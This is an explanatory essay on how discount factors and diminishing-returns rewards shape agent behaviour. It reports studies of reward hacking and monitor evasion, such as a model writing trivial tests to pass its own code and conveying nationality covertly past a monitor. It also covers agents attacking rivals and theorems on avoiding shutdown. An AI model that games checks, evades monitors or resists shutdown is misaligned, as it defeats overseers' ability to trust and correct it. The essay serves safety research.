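*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one discount factor for steps within an attempt at a task and a second between whole attempts. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what happened and uses it in the next attempt. The second discount factor is 0.6 by default, so an equally fast success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third.

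Suppose an agent has three attempts to solve a task. It can try to solve it directly, with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt, or use the first attempt only to explore and then have an 80 per cent chance on each of the others. With a discount factor of 0.6 between attempts, exploring first is worth 0.54 and the direct approach 0.48. With a factor of 0.4, exploring first is worth 0.35 and the direct approach 0.41. The two are worth the same at a factor of about 0.5. This agrees with the designers' reasoning that a low discount factor favours quick success and a high one favours early exploration.

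LaMer raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures compare the complete methods, so they don't measure how much the discount factor contributed.

*Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) includes the discount factor in the reward for exploring. Its agents navigate websites, phones and computers, and keep a written memory of what they have seen. The exploration reward is the larger of two estimates. The first is how useful the agent's current memory is for completing the task. The second is how useful the memory would be with the newly seen state added, multiplied by γ². The factor is squared because exploring takes at least two steps, one to see something new and another to use it.

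New information therefore increases this reward only if it makes the memory more than 1/γ² times as useful. The memory has to become 23 per cent more useful at γ = 0.9 and four times as useful at γ = 0.5, while any improvement is enough at γ = 1.

Hua and colleagues varied γ from 0.5 to 1 and found that higher values generally led to more exploration. When γ was too high, the agents explored too much and collected irrelevant information, which made their final decisions worse. An intermediate value therefore worked best.

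Their training method also had to correct for a side effect of discounting. An exploratory action comes earlier than the action that completes the task, so it has a lower discounted return. If the algorithm compares the two directly, it undervalues exploration. Hua and colleagues therefore compare an action only with others taken in the same state after the same number of visits. Without this grouping, both exploration and the agents' success rates rose at first and then collapsed.

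## Does a far-sighted agent take less, or more?

An agent with a high γ values future rewards, so it has a reason to leave something for later and may take less now. That reason is strongest when the agent is sure to benefit from what it leaves.

### A stock that grows

Suppose an agent alone owns a fish stock that grows by 5 per cent a step, and it earns a reward of 1 for each tonne it catches. A tonne left in the water becomes 1.05 tonnes one step later, which is worth 1.05γ now. The agent should leave the fish to grow if 1.05γ is greater than 1, which means γ must be above 1/1.05, or about 0.952. An agent with γ = 0.95 catches everything at once, while one with γ = 0.96 waits.

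Colin Clark applied this reasoning to real fisheries in a 1973 article, *The economics of over-exploitation*. He pointed out that even a sole owner may profit most by wiping out a species that grows more slowly than money in the bank. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition.

If the stock grew by 5 per cent forever, the agent with γ = 0.96 would never catch anything, because waiting one more step would always be better. Real stocks grow more slowly as they become crowded. In the standard model, the growth rate falls linearly from 5 per cent for a tiny stock to zero at the maximum size, K. If the agent leaves a stock of S, leaving one more tonne adds 0.05(1 − 2S/K) tonnes of growth by the next step. The agent does best to hold the stock at the size where this extra growth equals (1−γ)/γ, the interest rate that corresponds to γ, and to catch only the growth.

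| γ | Stock the owner keeps, as % of K | Catch per step, as % of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | everything at once, then nothing |
| 0.96 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 1.20 |
| 0.999 | 49 | 1.25 |

The far-sighted owner takes less at first but far more in the long run. If the stock starts at 40 per cent of K, the owner with γ = 0.95 takes all of it in one step. The owner with γ = 0.99 has taken more in total after 34 steps, and 30 times as much after 1,000.

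*The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Lee and Pannu, 1979) qualifies the simple threshold. In its model, the benefit of a catch is not proportional to its size, and an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the stock starts small.

The model also leaves out the cost of fishing, which usually falls when fish are plentiful. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, studied four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy. In all four, the stock that gave the largest discounted profit was bigger than the one that gave the largest sustained catch, whereas in the table above it is always smaller. A University of Washington press release, *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), presented the finding as contrary to Clark's. So an impatient owner may still conserve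 a stock if scarcity makes fishing expensive.

### When others share the stock

A tonne left in the water is worth 1.05γ if the agent is certain to catch it later, and 1.05γq if it has probability q of doing so. With two equally fast fishers, q is about one half, so the tonne is worth at most 0.525 even at γ = 1. Both should catch what they can now, however far-sighted they are. A rival has much the same effect as a risk of being stopped, since either can prevent the agent from collecting a later reward. Once the chance of losing the tonne exceeds 4.8 per cent a step, no discount factor up to 1 makes waiting worthwhile.

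Perolat, Beattie and colleagues tested learning agents on a problem of this kind in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Their agents collect apples on a grid, and apples regrow faster where more remain. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10 per cent chance of regrowing an apple at each step. With one or two nearby the chance is 1 per cent, and with none it is zero, so if an agent strips a patch, no apples regrow there for the rest of the episode. Each agent learns separately, using a deep Q-network with a default γ of 0.99.

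A lone agent on a small map learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing. Perolat and colleagues then put twelve agents on a larger map, designed so that no single agent could strip it of apples. Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes, while the agents were still poor at finding them. As the agents improved, they began to use up all the apples on the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

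The default γ was the same with one agent as with twelve, so a lack of foresight doesn't explain the collapse. No agent could save the apples by holding back, because the others would have eaten whatever it left.

The apples later recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time, not because the agents became more restrained. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps, and after about 1,500 episodes the agents used it more and more. The total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used up the apples much sooner.

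In another test, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent drove the others out of a territory, kept the apples there healthy, and collected more than its rivals. It harvested sustainably because the beam had in effect made it the territory's sole owner. Perolat and colleagues also mixed agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 in one experiment, but they drew no conclusion about foresight from it.

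### Attacking a rival as an investment

The clearest test of γ itself comes from an earlier study with a similar beam. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. Each apple is worth 1 and reappears after a fixed delay, so leaving apples unpicked has no benefit. Two hits from the beam remove a player for a set time. The attacker gets no reward for this but can then collect apples without competition.

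Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired the beam while both players were in the game. Agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents with a higher γ were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues think this is probably because an attack brings a reward only later.

Suppose two agents each collect half an apple per step. One attacks the other, spending five steps aiming and collecting nothing, then has the apples to itself for 25 steps and collects one per step. It gives up 2.5 apples and later gains an extra 12.5. With discounting, the attack breaks even at a γ of about 0.87, so an agent with γ = 0.8 keeps picking apples and one with γ = 0.9 attacks. This is the usual choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, except that the patient choice harms the other agent.

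When apples were very abundant, even agents with a high γ did not learn to attack. Apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival.

The result from the second game, Wolfpack, is harder to explain. Two wolves chase a prey, and each earns more if both are close by at the capture. Agents with a higher γ hunted alone more often. One would expect foresight to encourage hunting together, because waiting for a partner also means giving up time now for a larger reward later. Leibo and colleagues offer the delayed-reward explanation only for Gathering.

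Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less likely to attack or hunt alone. Agents with a low γ may have attacked less because they failed to learn how, rather than because they learned it wasn't worthwhile. The experiment shows that foresight can make agents more aggressive, but two small games aren't enough to establish how often it does. Later researchers used a modified version of Gathering to test rewards with diminishing returns.

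### Why far-sighted agents keep their options open

A more general argument links foresight to power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They treat each goal as a reward function, work out the best value an agent could obtain from a given state under each one, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

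V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a discounted total into a reward per step, which keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Imagine an agent at a fork. If it goes left, it is shut down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay forever in any room but not in the corridor. We don't know its goal, so we give every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one random draw. The corridor has a power of 0.9, the average of the best of nine draws.

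An agent with γ = 0 compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so shutdown is better for half of all reward functions. An agent with γ near 1 gives the corridor almost no weight and compares shutdown with the best of the nine rooms. In general, shutdown is best for a fraction 0.5 − 0.4γ of reward functions.

| γ | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
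| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| close to 1 | 10% |

Power can also depend on γ. If the agent had to pass through a second corridor to reach the rooms, the first corridor would have a power of 0.5 + 0.4γ. A very short-sighted agent would gain almost nothing from having nine rooms two steps away.

Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind without assuming that rewards are random. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. An action "tends" to be optimal if it beats the alternative in at least as many of these versions as it loses.

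One of their results holds at every γ, but only if the options that follow one action include an exact copy of the options that follow the other. The fork doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can stay shut down but can't stay in the corridor. If it could stay in the corridor, going right would tend to be optimal at any γ.

Another result needs much less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximise average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state when they could settle in others. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so it tends to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck with one final screen, while a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, including many that look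 nothing like the game's usual score.

Less is certain when γ is slightly below 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether such actions also tend to be optimal for γ near 1. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The link between foresight and avoiding shutdown is one reason to consider short horizons as a safety measure.

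### Objections to the power-seeking argument

An agent can keep its options open without being acquisitive. The agent at the fork avoids shutdown under most reward functions, but then it goes to the room with the highest reward and stays there. Having a choice of rooms is useful to it only because it can then pick the best one. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet know when agents that seek power would take it from others.

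The most powerful option is not always the best. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Another action leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the third end state is the best one.

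Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argue that machines need not share the human instinct for power. Turner and colleagues reply that their results assume no such instinct. At the fork, going right is usually better because nine of the ten places where the agent can settle are on that side.

The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment that it can observe completely. Trained systems rarely meet either condition. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to a broad class of "retargetable" decision procedures, which can be directed towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. For these, the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. This extension removes the assumption of optimality, but it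 counts possible settings without establishing which ones training is likely to produce.

Designers also don't choose rewards at random. An agent at the fork that was rewarded only for being shut down would go left at every γ. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

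### When an agent can run out of resources

Foresight can also make an agent more careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and earns nothing more. The agent maximises its total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, so its horizon is the number of steps left.

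One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. The user ends the conversation when it runs out. At each turn, the assistant can do one of three things:

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average if the agent can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

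When plenty of patience remains, the assistant gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average reward. When it has a budget of 10 and one turn left, it gives the extremely detailed answer. A loss of 100 is then no worse for the assistant than a loss of 10, because either would end the conversation.

With a small budget and many turns ahead, the assistant asks for more detail until it has built up enough patience to take a risk. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that it stopped choosing the risky answer when the number of turns left was somewhere between 100 and 200, which is consistent with a rough calculation. With 200 turns left, worth about 7 each, a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation loses about 70 in expected reward. Asking safe questions until the budget rises from 10 to 21, just enough to survive a loss of 20, forgoes only about 60. With 100 turns left, the expected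 loss from the risk falls to about 35, so the risk is worth taking.

The user may lose the full 100 even though the assistant's loss stops at 10. A larger penalty would not help, since the assistant already ignores any loss beyond its budget. The designer would have to reward a safer action instead, which is sure to work only if that action can't lead to the bad outcome. A longer horizon would also make the assistant more cautious when its budget is low, but possibly too cautious for a user who just wants an answer.

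Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a single resource, known probabilities and perfectly rational agents, so real systems may behave differently. The assistant in their model cautiously accepts small rewards for a while because it would lose all later ones if patience ran out, not because it seeks less reward overall.

A higher γ therefore makes an agent more patient but does not limit how much it tries to collect. The fish owner's best policy depends on γ, the growth rate and the size of the stock, but not on how much the owner has already caught. To make the owner stop when it has enough, the designer would have to change the reward.

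## Does training on a short horizon produce a short-sighted agent?

An agent that gains nothing from later consequences has no reason to prepare for them. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed myopic training, in which the learning algorithm rewards each action only for its immediate result, as it does when γ = 0. Such training gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown for the sake of later rewards, or to spend early steps setting up a trick that brings a reward at the end.

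An agent trained on a short horizon does badly at long tasks. With γ = 0, it never replaces a worn engine or leaves fish in the water to grow. The agent may also turn out less short-sighted than its designers intended, because γ is a setting of the learning algorithm and other things also shape the agent.

### What γ leaves open

γ affects which behaviour the algorithm reinforces, but it doesn't install a preference about time in the agent. A neural network's behaviour also depends on its data and on any earlier training.

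Developers first train language models to predict the next token of human text, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that such models can still produce coherent paragraphs. They also warn that if developers instil a "character" in a model, it may pursue multi-step schemes that its reinforcement learning does not directly encourage. They cite Richard Ngo, who questioned myopic training in 2020 partly because a trained model may itself learn to optimise for something as it works.

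Training with γ = 0 removes the incentive to plan for later rewards, but it does not penalise planning itself. If a model already follows a long plan, and each step earns as much immediate reward as the alternatives, this training does not favour changing the plan.

### Cooperating with a future self

A second process that selects among learners can also produce foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

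| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should defect, so Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a sign that training had failed to keep the agent short-sighted.

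A simple learner with γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Every learner still had γ = 0, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common when the population was larger (the tests used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and when selection was more frequent.

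Selection was based on each learner's latest reward, which depends partly on its previous action. A learner that has been defecting gets −0.5 and one that has been cooperating gets 0, so selection can favour cooperators even while each learner's own updates push it towards defecting.

Two control experiments separated possible causes. In one, an outer learning algorithm maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, that is, when the outer algorithm was more far-sighted than the inner one.

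The other control used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer process. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so it can credit its current action with a reward that came from its previous one. When Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting for −0.5 and started it as if it had just cooperated, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

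Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with 10 learners and selection after every step.

Context swapping did not help in a simulated news service, where a recommender learned to predict what users would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so it shows that selection can strengthen them but gives little evidence of how large they are in real services.

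The agents in the prisoner's dilemma were tiny, each with a single number as its policy. But developers of large systems also select among versions of a model, for instance by keeping the one that does best on long tasks. This selection could favour foresight even if every update used γ = 0.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method that keeps the short horizon but is meant to recover the lost performance. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and because people may not understand a long strategy well enough to notice that it is bad.

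Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. After each action, the agent receives any immediate reward. An overseer then judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without observing what it actually leads to, and this judgement becomes a second reward. The algorithm updates the agent's choice using only the sum of the two, so no later reward flows back to the action. The agent therefore learns to pick the action that maximises

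r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In the Bellman equation, the second term is γ times the expected value of the next state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the true value of continuing optimally, MONA finds the best policy. If the approval equals the value of an expert taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns these values from outcomes, including the outcomes of tricks that no overseer understands.

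A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing a trick for a later step.

### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each comparison.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a small reward for valid and correct tests, and a larger one for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to make its own tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Under MONA, easy tests earned the model no extra reward at the test-writing step. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.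 The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

In the second environment, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it using only that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, but the data were designed so that using nationality increased the reward. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries, while the MONA model did not.

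The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a reward of 1, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. The agent became more likely to do this as its training horizon grew. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one box as intended. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

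Farquhar and colleagues also started one Camera Dropbox agent from a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating. Short-horizon training can therefore remove a long plan an agent already has, if the overseer gives the early steps low scores. In this experiment, the approval came from a policy known to behave well, and designers of a real system may not have such a policy.

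*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast using the original project's published data. Agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent under MONA. These figures do not come from an independent retraining of the agents.

Heath then trained new agents with an overseer that had itself learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that mostly fails at the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would prevent cheating by a capable agent.

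### What MONA gives up

By design, MONA earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training. The Go program AlphaGo once baffled experts with a move that later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have struggled to learn that move because an overseer would not have seen its value in advance. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and developed it for later systems whose strategies people can't reliably check.

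The method also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could write code that simply returns the answers its tests expect. The designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be hard with a very capable agent.

The overseer's approval must also stay independent of outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the loan decisions of a second, fixed model, the agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. If the overseer waited for the real outcome and passed it on as approval, MONA would be the same as ordinary training.

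A designer can choose a horizon of several steps as a compromise. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a fixed cut-off rather than a moderate γ, because rewards beyond the cut-off have no direct influence, while under a moderate γ a later reward can still matter if it is large enough. Even with a cut-off, a short-sighted agent may take the first step of a hack by accident if that step earns a high reward by itself, and then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

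A LessWrong discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* raises a broader objection to building far-sighted systems out of short-sighted parts. If the whole system plans well over long periods, either the parts were not short-sighted or the whole is a far-sighted reasoner with the usual dangers. MONA agents are indeed meant to behave with foresight. Their safety depends on learning only plans that make sense to the overseer, so it is limited by the overseer's judgement.

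### What language models choose when asked

*Utility Engineering* (2025) also put the economists' question to language models, asking them to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after a delay. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. The paper infers that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish this, since a hyperbolic curve with a high κ is very steep. The analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

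Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard 27-question test and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls. If the rates are per day, as is usual for this test, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for the people and after more than 200 days for the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

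They then asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, when the money had to arrive within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, picked the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, and some of the smaller ones did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Choosing the later sum can therefore reflect a failure to use the deadline rather than patience.

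Other tests also found irregular choices. Any chooser, patient or impatient, should wait more often as the later sum grows and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no such pattern in most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering. Because choices can be irregular, *EconEvals* (2025) reports a reliability score alongside the annual interest rate that best fits a model's choices. For delays of a year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models in this test were choosing on behalf of a user, so the rate may describe what they treat as suitable advice.

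The wording of the question can also change the answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's choices without changing the prompt, by adding a signal to its internal activity. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

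None of these figures estimates the model's training γ, which applies to tokens or turns, while the questions concern dollars and months. If a model discounted money with γ = 1, it would wait any length of time for one extra dollar. GPT-4o's human-like curve more plausibly comes from text written by people. To measure the effect of γ, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different values of γ and compare their behavior on tasks outside their training.

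Such a comparison would have to look at behaviour as well as answers. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in what they choose, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), earlier comparisons found that the two differ substantially. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the preferences researchers elicit from models do not always predict their later behaviour. A choice between imaginary sums of money falls between stated and revealed preference, because the model chooses but receives nothing and never has to wait. A model may answer that it would wait a year for a larger sum and still take shortcuts on a long programming task.

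## How does a reward with diminishing returns change what an agent wants?

In most of the examples so far, reward was proportional to what the agent took, so the hundredth fish counted as much as the first. A designer can instead make each further unit add less. If the reward is the square root of the amount, one unit is worth 1 and ten units are worth about 3.2. Economists call the extra reward from one more unit its marginal utility, and they call a reward concave if marginal utility falls as the amount rises. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls an agent concave if it values additional resources less the more it already has.

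### A fixed stock of 100

Suppose an agent has 100 units of food that neither grow nor spoil, and decides at each step how much to eat. If its reward is proportional to the amount it eats, a unit is worth 1 now and γ one step later. For any γ below 1, the agent should eat all 100 units in the first step.

Now let the reward be ln(c), the natural logarithm of the amount c eaten at that step. Marginal utility is then 1/c, so an extra unit is worth 0.1 to an agent that is eating 10 and 0.02 to one that is eating 50. If the agent moves a little food from this step to the next, it loses 1/cₜ per unit and gains γ/cₜ₊₁. Under the best plan no such move can help, so the two must be equal:

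1/cₜ = γ/cₜ₊₁, and therefore cₜ₊₁ = γcₜ

Each meal is γ times the one before. If the first meal is c₀, the meals add up to c₀/(1−γ). This sum must equal 100, so c₀ = 100(1−γ). The agent eats 10, then 9, then 8.1 when γ = 0.9, and 50, then 25, then 12.5 when γ = 0.5. At every step, it eats a fraction 1−γ of what is left.

After ten steps, the agent with γ = 0.9 still has 35 units, while the one with γ = 0.5 has 0.1. Both eventually use up practically the whole stock, as the agent with the linear reward did, so the logarithm affects only the timing.

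### Curvature and discounting

A family of curves lets us vary how strongly the reward bends. Its marginal utility is c^(−σ), where σ (sigma) measures curvature. A linear reward has σ = 0, a square root has σ = 0.5 and a logarithm has σ = 1. If the stock also grows by a factor R at each step, a unit left alone becomes R units, and the same reasoning gives

cₜ₊₁/cₜ = (γR)^(1/σ)

For a stock that doesn't grow, R is 1, and the agent takes the same share of the remainder at every step:

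| γ | σ = 0.5 (square root) | σ = 1 (logarithm) | σ = 2 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 29% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 10% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A higher γ slows the agent down by giving later meals more weight, while a stronger curve does so by making uneven meals less rewarding. Someone who only watched the agent eat from a fixed stock could not tell the two apart, because an agent with γ = 0.5 and σ = 6.6 eats 10, 9 and 8.1, the same as a logarithmic agent with γ = 0.9.

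The two agents behave differently when the stock grows. If it grows by 20 per cent a step, the logarithmic agent with γ = 0.9 has γR = 1.08, so its meals get 8 per cent larger each step. The agent with γ = 0.5 has γR = 0.6, and its meals shrink by about 7 per cent. Whether meals grow or shrink depends only on whether γR is above 1, while curvature affects how fast they change.

Diminishing returns also remove the all-or-nothing choice that the fish owner faced. With a linear reward and 5 per cent growth, the owner with γ = 0.95 caught everything at once. With a logarithmic reward, the same owner catches 5 per cent of the stock at each step. If we ignore crowding, the stock shrinks by only 0.25 per cent a step and takes about 277 steps to halve. A short-sighted agent with a diminishing reward can do much less damage in the short run, though it still runs the stock down.

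### A curve on each step's reward

The designer has to decide which quantity should have diminishing returns. The simplest choice is the reward at each step. For example, the designer can replace r with ln(1+r), which leaves a reward of 0 unchanged. Without discounting, ten rewards of 1 are then worth 6.9 in total, while a single reward of 10 is worth 2.4, so the agent prefers many small rewards to one large reward with the same original total.

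The agent has no reason to take less overall. The curve applies to each step separately, so an eleventh reward of 1 on the next step adds 0.69, just as the first did. This also means the method needs no memory of past rewards. The new reward depends on the current state and action, as the old one did, so the Markov assumption holds and standard algorithms work unchanged.

The effect of diminishing returns, like that of discounting, depends on the length of a time step. Suppose a robot collects 10 units a second, and its reward for each step is ln(1 + units collected). If it makes one decision a second, it scores 2.4 a second, and if it makes ten, it scores 6.9. Speeding up the controller therefore also makes the reward more nearly proportional to the units collected, because the robot collects less in each step and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small range.

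### A curve on recent takings

A designer can instead reduce the reward according to how much the agent has taken recently, as in diminishing reward shaping, a method researchers tested in 2018. Suppose the designer divides each reward by 1 plus the number of units the agent took in the last five steps. An agent that takes one unit at every step soon earns only 1/6 for each. If it stops for five steps, the next unit earns the full 1 again, which restores the agent's incentive to take it.

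This rule is too weak to make pausing worthwhile. The agent earns an average of 1/6 per step whether it takes a unit every step, every second step, every third or every sixth. If the designer divides by the square instead, the agent earns only 1/36 per step by taking a unit every step, but still earns 1/6 by taking one every sixth step, so it does better to wait. Diminishing rewards don't always make an agent restrained, so the designer has to check how fast the reward per unit falls.

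Such a rule breaks the Markov assumption if the state doesn't include recent takings, because the same action in the same state can earn 1 on one occasion and 1/6 on another. Adding the last five takings to the state fixes this. The agent needs all five separately because it has to know which one will drop out of the window next. If the rule uses a fading average of past takings instead, the state needs only one extra number.

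### A curve on the total

If an agent's score is the square root of everything it has ever taken, the first unit adds 1 to the score and the hundred-and-first adds about 0.05. Waiting doesn't make the next unit worth more, because the total doesn't shrink. The agent must know its running total, W. Once the state includes W, the designer can set the reward for taking r units at each step to √(W+r) − √W. Including W also multiplies the number of states, so the bus engine's two states become 202 if the agent counts from 0 to 100.

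The payments add up to the square root of the final total only if γ = 1. With a lower γ, earlier payments count for more than later ones, so the agent still has a reason to hurry. To apply the square root to the discounted return itself, the designer would have to include both the discounted sum so far and the number of elapsed steps in the state.

Even if returns diminish as the total grows, the agent keeps taking more, because each unit still adds some reward. It stops only if taking a unit also subtracts from the reward. If the effort of taking each unit subtracts 0.01, the agent stops at about 2,500 units, where the next one adds only 0.01.

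### Risk aversion

A concave reward on the total also makes an agent averse to risk. If the reward is the square root of the total, a sure 50 units gives a reward of 7.1, while an even chance of 100 or nothing gives an expected reward of 5, although both average 50 units. The agent would give up the gamble for any sure amount above 25. An agent with a linear reward is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 50.

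A curve on each step's reward has a weaker effect than a curve on the total, because only the curve on the total gives the agent a reason to avoid staking everything on one event. Suppose an agent gets either 10 units or nothing at each of ten steps, decided by one coin toss for all ten steps or a new toss at each step. With a curve on each step, both arrangements have the same expected value, because the chances at each step are the same. With a square root of the total, the expected value is 6.97 for separate tosses and 5 for a single toss.

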